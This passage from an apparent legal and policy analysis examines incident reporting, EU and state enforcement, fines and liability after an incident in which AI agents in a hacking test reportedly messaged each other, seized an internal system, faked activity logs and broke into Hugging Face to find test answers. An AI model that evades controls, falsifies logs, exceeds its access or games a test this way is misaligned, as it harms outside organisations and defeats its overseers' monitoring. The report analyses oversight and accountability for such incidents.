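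| Serious cyberattack that injures nobody | Only if catastrophic, or if the model deceived its developer | Same as California | Same as California | Reportable within 5 days |

### Who knew what about Hugging Face

The attack arose from a routine test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some agents searched online for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. The dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report on the incident.

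| Date (2026) | Events | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training leave each other messages on an internal system and reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI sees some of this |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert and responders trace it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and switch it off | Incident responders, though their leaders do not grasp that the agents are communicating |
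| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Nobody yet connects this with OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask about its own data | Neither company knows the source |
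| July 19–20 | After a new alert, OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and informs the company | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | Everyone |

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told the victim the same day and the public the next, faster than any of the state laws would have required. But staff had seen warning signs over the previous eight weeks, in May, in June and on July 5, and OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". Before the attack, on July 6, OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about one part of the problem, the flaw that the agents had used, but public officials heard nothing.

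A reporting duty could have made the most difference on July 5. If the agents' takeover of an internal system had been a reportable incident, a 72-hour limit would have required a report to officials by July 8, three days before the break-in. California's 15-day limit would have allowed the report to wait until July 20, a week after the break-in ended. An official who had read the report could have asked why OpenAI had restarted its tests. That might not have been enough, because the reporting rules give nobody the power to halt a test. But OpenAI's leaders would have had to find out what their responders knew.

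### "Did not meet the threshold"

California officials did not think OpenAI owed them a report, even after the attack. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. Pho (2026) reported the testimony in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

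The Illinois law was not in force in July, but its definition matches California's word for word, so the same analysis applies to both. The attack injured nobody and the agents did not steal model weights, so the clauses on loss of control and theft do not apply. The definition of catastrophic risk does describe unsupervised cyberattacks, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold, which excludes a fall in a company's share price.

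The deception clause is harder to dismiss. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and according to METR's inquiry they faked parts of their activity logs. They did this during an evaluation, but the clause exempts only evaluations designed to bring out "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and describes the escape as unintended. Some of the May episodes took place in training runs, which the exception would not cover.

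The question is then whether the agents' conduct showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". In its report, OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization", which is some evidence of an increase. A lawyer for the company could answer that breaking into one firm to find test answers is very different from killing 50 people. Snow's reading is therefore defensible, but Illinois officials could read the same words the other way. If they agree with California, their shorter deadline will not help with an attack like this one.

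New York's act had a broader definition before the amendments of March 2026. According to a summary on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, developers would have had to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". The agents' conduct fits that example well, though the state would still have had to link it to critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill lacked specificity, and New York adopted California's definition less than four months before the attack.

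The Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow trigger, telling Mission Local that the legislature had not meant AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident to the state. That is reasonable for routine incidents, since an emergency office has no use for reports of the phishing and stolen laptops that any business suffers. The defense is weaker here because the developer's own models carried out the attack. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom added that the legislature had designed SB 53 so that lawmakers could update it as threats changed.

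Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He had an interest in saying so, because he was running for Congress partly on his record on AI. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when the law passed, and that it was still unclear "if anyone is actually complying".

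Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that on August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

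This wording would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but probably not what responders found on July 5, because the system the agents had taken over belonged to OpenAI. It would bring officials in once an outsider was at risk, but might leave the company to handle earlier warnings on its own. To cover those warnings too, the legislature could also count any case in which a model gains control of a system without authorisation from the model's developer.

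### Incidents that surfaced months later

In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

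The American state laws would not have helped Australia much even with a broader trigger. California's office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the act does not mention foreign governments. Neither California's nor Illinois's reporting rules require a developer to tell the victim. A victim who does not know about a breach cannot change its passwords or check what is missing, so a duty to tell victims may be the most useful one to add. Developers would also find it hard to call this duty burdensome, since OpenAI told Hugging Face within hours of making the connection.

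Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. By October 16, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them, because a quieter company would have escaped the criticism this exposed it to.

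But a company that reports voluntarily decides which cases to count. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California's later lawsuit alleges OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. That figure is an allegation, and it may rest on a different definition from OpenAI's count of 19. Without a common definition, people outside the company can't tell whether the 19 cases are most of the problem or a small part of it. They also can't fairly compare OpenAI with a developer that has published three cases, which may be safer or may just disclose less.

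### Employees who report

An internal team at OpenAI saw some of the agents' behaviour in May, long before any official could have. Whether a member of such a team could safely have reported it to officials would depend on their job.

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct it, and may not use a contract to prevent the report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

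Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Whoever uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused, see the disclosures every quarter. This could have helped at OpenAI, where the responders' findings of early July did not fully reach the leaders in charge of incident response. In practice, however, the channel may not keep employees anonymous. If only four people worked on a test, a detailed complaint about it more or less identifies its author.

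An employee in California who suffers retaliation for a disclosure can sue the developer. If the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can order a temporary remedy while the case continues and make the developer pay a successful employee's legal fees.

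Illinois copied the protections but left out these remedies. Its act also states that it creates no private right of action, and it does not list retaliation among the offences that carry a fine. An employee there would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

The main criticism of SB 53 is that its whistleblower protections cover too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, faults late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks, while SB 53 protects only employees. Even a staff engineer who maintains the research network may not qualify, though that engineer might be the first to notice an AI agent somewhere it should not be.

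Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. It is much more useful for reporting a false statement that a developer has published than for reporting a danger that breaks no law. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, so a network engineer who had gone to them in June would have struggled to name a law that the company was breaking.

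Who can receive a protected disclosure matters as much as who can make one, as a dispute at OpenAI suggests. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

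The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. Companies need to be able to enforce confidentiality rules, and safety researchers can break them like anyone else. But if Korbak's account is accurate, it points to a gap in SB 53. Safety researchers are among the employees most likely to be covered by the act, but its list of recipients includes neither outside evaluators nor the press. Its main protection would not cover information that a researcher gave to METR, even if it would have covered the same information in a letter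 to the attorney general. That gap will matter more as developers come to rely on outside evaluators. A legislature could close it by adding evaluators that the developer has engaged, who are usually already bound to confidentiality.

### Too many reports or too few

A broad trigger for reporting can produce too many reports, as it has in banking. American banks face heavy penalties if they fail to report a suspicious transaction, but are rarely penalized for reporting an innocent one. In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports. The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that very high fines for failing to report can leave investigators knowing less, because banks then report almost everything and the important cases get lost. An AI developer's lawyers could respond to a vague trigger in the same way, by filing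 hundreds of cautious notices that reveal very little.

Frontier AI has far fewer companies, however. If ten developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, about the number that California alleges for OpenAI, the state would receive 800 reports, and a small team could read all of them. The reporting trigger still needs careful wording, because models misunderstand their users many times a day, and a trigger that covered every unrequested action would be unworkable. Singer and colleagues, who defend SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, accept that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They list the sorting of incident reports among the early choices that will shape how the law works.

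Silence about failures can also cause harm. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares anything. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and has no other recent violation, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports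 a year, which suggests that a well-run office can handle far more reports than frontier AI is likely to produce.

Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it passed a law that required aviation staff to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and gave immunity from punishment to those who filed them. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, records that Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the scheme began and 980 in its first year. Many of the new reports must have been about minor events, but 40 to 50 involved aircraft that had come too close to each other, about three times as many as before. The old system had presumably been missing most of these cases, since flying is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year. Because Denmark introduced all three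 measures together, the 
figures cannot show which contributed most to the increase in reports.

Protecting staff from blame is not enough if they do not know what to report. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared patients' records with hospitals' internal reporting systems and found that the systems had picked up only about 14 percent of the events in which care had harmed a patient. In most of the missed cases, staff had not regarded the event as something to report. The same could easily happen at an AI developer. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the alert on June 27, linked it to a test and let the test go on, and nothing suggests that they were hiding anything.

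Immunity also suits a pilot better than a company. A pilot who reports a mistake gains little beyond avoiding a penalty, and the airline remains liable for any harm. A developer with the same protection could escape the consequences of its executives' deliberate decision by reporting it afterwards. A legislature could instead bar officials from using the report itself as evidence in a penalty case, but let them prove the same facts from the company's files. It could also limit this protection to events that the company reports promptly and that harmed no one outside it.

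Such a promise would fit a confidential duty to report near misses inside the company, such as the takeover that OpenAI's responders found on July 5. Secrecy is much harder to justify once a model has broken into somebody else's systems, because the victim needs to know at once and other companies may be next. Similarly, pilots can report near misses in confidence, but investigators publish their findings after a crash.

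## Investigation and punishment by public authorities

Officials learn from an incident report that something has gone wrong, but under the state laws they may learn little more. To find out why, they need the power to demand files, test the model and question staff. They also need a penalty or an order strong enough that the developer cannot ignore it. The European Union now has wide powers of this kind over AI developers, while California has had to rely on laws that predate AI.

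### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could only ask them to cooperate. On August 2, 2026, it gained powers that *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as three steps of increasing severity: demanding documents, evaluating the model and requiring changes.

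The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to request the technical documentation that the Act requires and anything else it needs to judge whether a developer complies. The Commission must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. The Commission also reserves the right to interview staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

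If the documents are not enough, the Commission's AI Office can test the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and it can appoint outside experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers ask for the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. METR's team at OpenAI, by comparison, could not search the company's systems and had to work from the records it received.

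Finally, under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can tell a developer to meet its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can demand measures against a systemic risk (the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models) only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding without doing this evaluation first. Oddly, the article does not require an evaluation before the Commission orders a model withdrawn, only that the step be "necessary and appropriate".

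The Act calls all of these "requests", but a developer that refuses one risks the same maximum fine as a developer that breaks the main rules. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". Without such a rule, a developer with something to hide would do best to ignore the request and pay a small penalty.

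In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if the evidence at first sight points to a breach. Before it fines a company, however, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers work better against some dangers than others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models in OpenAI's own tests. Those models were not on sale, so a sales ban would not have affected them. The Commission could threaten to restrict OpenAI's existing products until the company made its tests safer, but OpenAI would surely reply that those products were not at fault.

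The AI Office is also short of people. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In July the Commission was adding another 38 people, according to Fortune. A study that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. By comparison, the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan alone during the London Whale losses.

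The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions three sources of help for the office: a panel of 60 independent experts, a confidential channel for people who work with developers, and another for companies that build products on somebody else's model. These companies may prove useful because they test the models daily and have a commercial reason to complain.

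### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic when its powers began, according to Foo's July 31 report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing.

By late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. When the first round is this broad, a company that receives a routine questionnaire cannot complain that the regulator has singled it out, and the regulator can learn from the answers what is normal in the industry.

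Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the two companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies but said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On October 9 the Commission called a special meeting of its expert panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

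On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A European Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So by early December the Commission had not accused or fined OpenAI or Anthropic. It had asked, among other things, whether the agents had breached any organisation based in the EU.

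The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research and for testing before a model goes on sale. Lawyers who doubt that the Commission can act point out that both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a sign that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during their internal research. This argument is stronger for a model that later went on sale than for one that was never released, because selling the model obliged the developer to assess its risks, and its conduct during testing is part of that assessment. If the courts reject the argument altogether, the EU will have to change the Act to cover testing before sale.

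The Commission also has to consider the US government's reaction. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, The Next Web reports. A fine on an American AI company would probably bring a similar threat.

Even without such pressure, a penalty would take time. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months but fined nobody in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. At that pace, proceedings that begin this winter would end in a fine around the end of 2028, when developers will have replaced the models involved several times. Christoph nonetheless thinks platforms took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions.

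### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's foundation and its main company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two legal theories, neither of which is specific to AI.

One legal theory is unfair competition. California bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but left out or removed safeguards from the models it was testing, missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own policies. Under this theory, OpenAI's public statements about safety become evidence against it, much as a false accuracy figure would count against the triage model's seller.

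The other is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of many people at once. Courts first used it against people who blocked roads or ran foul-smelling workshops. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them.

States have had mixed results with nuisance claims against companies. Three former makers of lead paint agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after California courts held them responsible for a nuisance in people's homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it would not extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. California's case against OpenAI is more about how the company ran its own tests than about what it sold, so it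 resembles older cases about leaking factories. The state will still have to show a danger to the public at large, and OpenAI can argue that its agents broke into only a few organisations and that it has since improved its safeguards.

The state has OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control but apparently not the details. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to describe all the incidents it knows of, and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Without the internal records, officials cannot tell whether the cases were near-disasters or mostly minor incidents, such as an agent opening a web page it should not have.

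The records could also settle a smaller dispute over how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims that it found out only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, but according to OpenAI's technical report, its own staff made the connection first.

If OpenAI did refuse, California has less power to respond than the Commission would have. The Commission can fine a developer for withholding information, whereas a Californian official must ask a judge to enforce an unanswered subpoena. Bonta instead put the accusation into a lawsuit, which lets both sides demand documents but may take years.

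Smalley reports that the state has asked the court to stop the unfair practices, restore what people and organisations lost, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published its own report and an independent one and strengthened its safeguards since July, and that it had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations. But that is a reason to sue more companies, and it does not answer the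 charge about the subpoenas. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

California sued under general law rather than SB 53, its statute on frontier AI. The complaint's title page cites only the unfair competition law and the nuisance provisions of the state's civil code. State officials had concluded in August that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 also provides mainly for fines on developers that fail to publish, report, tell the truth or follow their own frameworks, whereas a court that finds a nuisance can order the company to end it.

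The drawback of general law is that it contains no standard for testing AI agents. A judge may have to decide, after hearing experts from both sides, how secure a test environment should have been in July 2026, and OpenAI could not have looked up the answer beforehand. Illinois officials could take the same route as Bonta. Under the Illinois act, the new duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies.

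### The largest possible fines

| Law | Maximum fine on the company | Who seeks or imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | The attorney general sues |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The attorney general sues |
| Illinois act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The attorney general sues |
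| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission decides |
| California's unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | The attorney general sues |

New York's legislature first passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but later amendments reduced them to a tenth of those amounts.

Illinois has an additional fine for a large developer that does not file its disclosure statement. The act forbids such a company to develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but the penalty is $1,000 a day. A company that ignored the ban for a year would pay $365,000, plus any fees it owed.

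The smallest figure in the table can produce the largest total, because the total depends on what a court counts as one violation. If the court counted each of OpenAI's 80 losses of control once, the maximum would be $200,000 for each defendant. If it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement about safety, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of the roughly 240,000 violations that stood after the appeal.

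### When a fine deters

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that people who consider breaking a law weigh what they would gain against what they can expect to lose. In its simplest form, a fine deters a breach only if

*p × F > G*

where *p* is the chance that the offender has to pay, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from the breach.

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $500 million promises in its framework to spend one more week testing each new model, then skips that week to release a model sooner. If all its sales depended on the new model, the early release would bring in one extra week's revenue, about $9.6 million ($500 million ÷ 52).

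| Fine | Chance of paying that would deter the breach |
|---|---|
| $1 million (state laws, first violation) | None, since even a certain fine is too small |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | None |
| $15 million (3% of revenue) | Above 64% |

The last figure is 9.6 ÷ 15. Strictly, the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million would apply to this company whenever a euro is worth more than a dollar. At $1.15 to the euro, the chance would need to exceed about 56 percent.

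The 64 percent is the same for companies of any size, because a week's revenue and a percentage fine grow together. A company with revenue of $50 billion would gain up to $960 million from the week, and a 3 percent fine would cost it $1.5 billion. The maximum state fine is $1 million regardless of the company's size, so this company could gain almost a thousand times that amount. A 3 percent fine equals 11 days of revenue, so on these assumptions it could not deter any developer from skipping a two-week test, even if the developer were certain to pay.

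The $9.6 million gain is an upper limit, because some customers would have bought the model a week later and the company has costs to cover. If it keeps 20 cents of each dollar as profit, the gain falls to $1.9 million. The EU's fine would then deter the breach if the chance of being fined were 13 percent, and a $3 million fine would do so at 64 percent. A $1 million fine would still be too small even if it were certain.

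Becker's condition leaves out much that matters to a company. A breach may drive away customers, lead to legal fees and take up months of managers' time, all of which discourage it. But the developer that releases first may win business that it keeps for years, and a fine in 2028 does little to worry a manager in 2026. The manager who skips the test may also collect a bonus for the launch and leave before the company pays the fine. The condition also leaves out harm to the public, so its result is the same whether the missing test would have caught a spelling mistake or a model that helps people make weapons.

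A small fine can make conduct worse. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, some of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The researchers suggested that parents had come to see the fine as the price of a service. AI developers may feel less moral obligation to begin with than those parents did, but a company with billions in revenue could easily see a $1 million fine the same way.

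However, a regulator can raise the chance of a penalty by acting. In a 2005 study of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine cut the statewide rate of violations by about two-thirds in the following year, mainly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other steps without a fine had no detectable effect. Mills regularly measure and report their discharges, so a regulator can spot their breaches far more easily than those of an AI laboratory. Still, the finding is a reason to bring a first case early, even if the fine is modest.

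### Orders, bans and deleted models

A court can also order a company to do something, stop doing something or hand over what it gained. Bonta's demand for profits reduces *G* in Becker's condition instead of raising *F*. But if the developer in the example expected to lose its $9.6 million gain half the time, it would still come out $4.8 million ahead on average. The court would have to add a fine of at least $9.6 million to remove the temptation.

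A developer cannot treat an order to change its conduct as a cost of doing business. If a court ordered OpenAI to monitor every training run and let an outside expert check that it did, OpenAI would be in contempt each time it failed. But the judge has to know what to order, and somebody has to inspect the company for years afterwards. An order that fits the models of 2026 may also make little sense for those of 2028.

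Bans act faster than fines. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy. The authority let the service return about four weeks later, after OpenAI had published clearer privacy information, given Europeans a way to object to its use of their data for training, and added an age check for Italian users. The authority didn't fine OpenAI for the same conduct until December 2024, about 20 months after the service returned.

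That ban was easier to impose than a similar one would be today, because ChatGPT was four months old and few businesses relied on it. Withdrawing a leading model now would interrupt work in hospitals, banks and government offices, which would complain to the authority within hours. Developers know this, so the threat of withdrawal is less believable even as it becomes more important. An authority could more easily impose a narrower restriction, such as stopping a developer from releasing new models while its current ones stay on sale, or barring agents from acting without approval.

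The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, has ordered companies to delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without telling them clearly. In 2021 the FTC made it destroy the models it had built from those pictures, but imposed no fine. In 2022 it ordered WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms built with data collected from young children without their parents' consent.

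For a frontier developer, deletion would be a far heavier penalty than any fine in the state laws, because training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The company would also lose what it broke the law to build. But the FTC reasoned that the companies had no right to a model made from data they had no right to. That reasoning does not easily apply to a developer that trained a model lawfully and then tested it carelessly. Deletion is also useless once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone may have a copy. And an authority that destroys a dangerous model loses the chance to find out why it was dangerous. It would often be better to order that the weights be kept in secure storage, where investigators but not customers can use them.

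The Illinois act provides for none of these remedies. Its penalties section covers only fines, so officials who wanted a model withdrawn would have to turn to other laws, as Bonta did.

### What authorities have imposed and collected

Most of the penalties against AI developers so far have come from privacy regulators, and many have not held.

| Developer | Authority | Penalty | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
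| Clearview AI | Italy, Greece and France (2022), Netherlands (2024) | €90.5 million in total, plus €5.2 million in France for disobeying the first decision | The company disputed that EU law applied to it, and no payment was publicly known by late 2025 |
| Clearview AI | Britain (2022) | £7.5 million | A tribunal annulled the fine in 2023, and a higher one revived the case in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Italy (2024) | €15 million | A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 |
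| Pieces Technologies | Texas (2024) | No fine | The company agreed to disclose how it measures accuracy |
| Rytr | FTC (2024) | No fine, but a ban on selling a tool that wrote reviews | The FTC cancelled its own order in December 2025 |

Clearview, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold facial recognition to police forces. It had no office or customers in the EU, so European regulators had little to seize and no market access to withdraw. They would have more influence over OpenAI or Anthropic, which both sell to European businesses.

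Italy's temporary ban led OpenAI to change its product within a month. Italy's fine against the company took much longer and was overturned on appeal. OpenAI had called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the period concerned. South Korea fined OpenAI far less, 3.6 million won (about $3,000), in 2023 after a fault exposed the personal details of 687 Korean users.

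The Texas case is the closest to the triage example. Pieces sold hospitals a tool that summarised patients' conditions for doctors and nurses, and advertised that it made severe errors less than once in 100,000 summaries. The state's attorney general found the figures probably inaccurate and obtained a settlement under an ordinary consumer protection law, without needing an AI statute. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but promised hospitals better information.

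No authority appears to have fined a developer yet for testing a frontier model unsafely, partly because the laws are so new. California does not seem to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months, and New York's and Illinois's fines are not yet available. The *p* in Becker's condition, the probability that a company pays, is also smaller than it looks, because the authority first has to discover the breach, prove it, win the appeal and collect the money. If it managed each step 80 percent of the time, which would be an excellent record, the company would pay in only 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of cases. A 3 percent fine would deter the developer in the example only if that chance were above 64 percent.

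### Candour and smaller firms

Raising fines because they are so rarely paid can discourage companies from admitting mistakes. OpenAI gave the attorney general's office its count of more than 80 losses of control, and the figure then appeared in the opening pages of the state's complaint. Some lawyers for other developers may now advise their clients not to count such incidents.

Suppose a developer believes that officials have a 20 percent chance of discovering a breach that carries a $15 million fine. If it stays silent, it loses $3 million on average. If it reports the breach and pays in full, it loses $15 million. To make reporting cheaper than silence, the authority would have to cut the fine by more than 80 percent for companies that come forward, so a small discount for cooperation would change very little.

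The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered large reductions in fines since the 1990s. A company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine. The agency may still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, so the company doesn't profit from the violation. The policy excludes repeat offenders and violations that caused serious harm.

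The other way to protect candour is to punish concealment more heavily than the original mistake. The EU can fine a company for supplying misleading information as well as for the breach itself. The Illinois act is weaker because it sets the same maximum fine for hiding an incident as for failing to publish a document, although the court can consider how severe the violation was. A developer that has already broken its own framework would therefore risk only one more fine of up to $3 million if it also hid an incident.

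Bonta accuses OpenAI of both losing control of its agents and refusing to explain how it happened. Other developers would learn more from a heavy penalty if the judge stated how much of it was for the refusal.

Critics also object that heavy sanctions favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and absorb a fine, over small ones that cannot. This objection is weak for the state laws, because only developers with revenue above $500 million can be fined for breaking the main safety duties. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. If anything, the fixed amount favours the largest companies, since it is only 0.002 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

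The objection is stronger in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies to every developer of general-purpose models and takes the higher of the two maximums, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory face a fine of €15 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, and it would be hard to defend one that bankrupted a small company over a late document. But investors cannot be sure what it will consider proportionate until it has decided a few cases. For AI systems, as opposed to general-purpose models, the Act already limits fines on small and medium-sized companies to the lower maximum. The same rule would cap the start-up's fine at €300,000.

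## Liability to the people harmed

Fines go to the state, so the triage patient would have to sue to recover the cost of her treatment. The new American safety laws give her no right to sue. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the safety duties. The Illinois General Assembly states explicitly that its act creates no private right of action, which is the right of a harmed person to sue under a statute.

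An injured person in Illinois can still sue for negligence or over a defective product, because the act leaves other laws intact. If the developer has violated its published framework, the person's lawyer can offer the violation as evidence of negligence.

### What an injured person has to prove

The patient would have to prove that the company broke a duty of care or sold a defective product, that this caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

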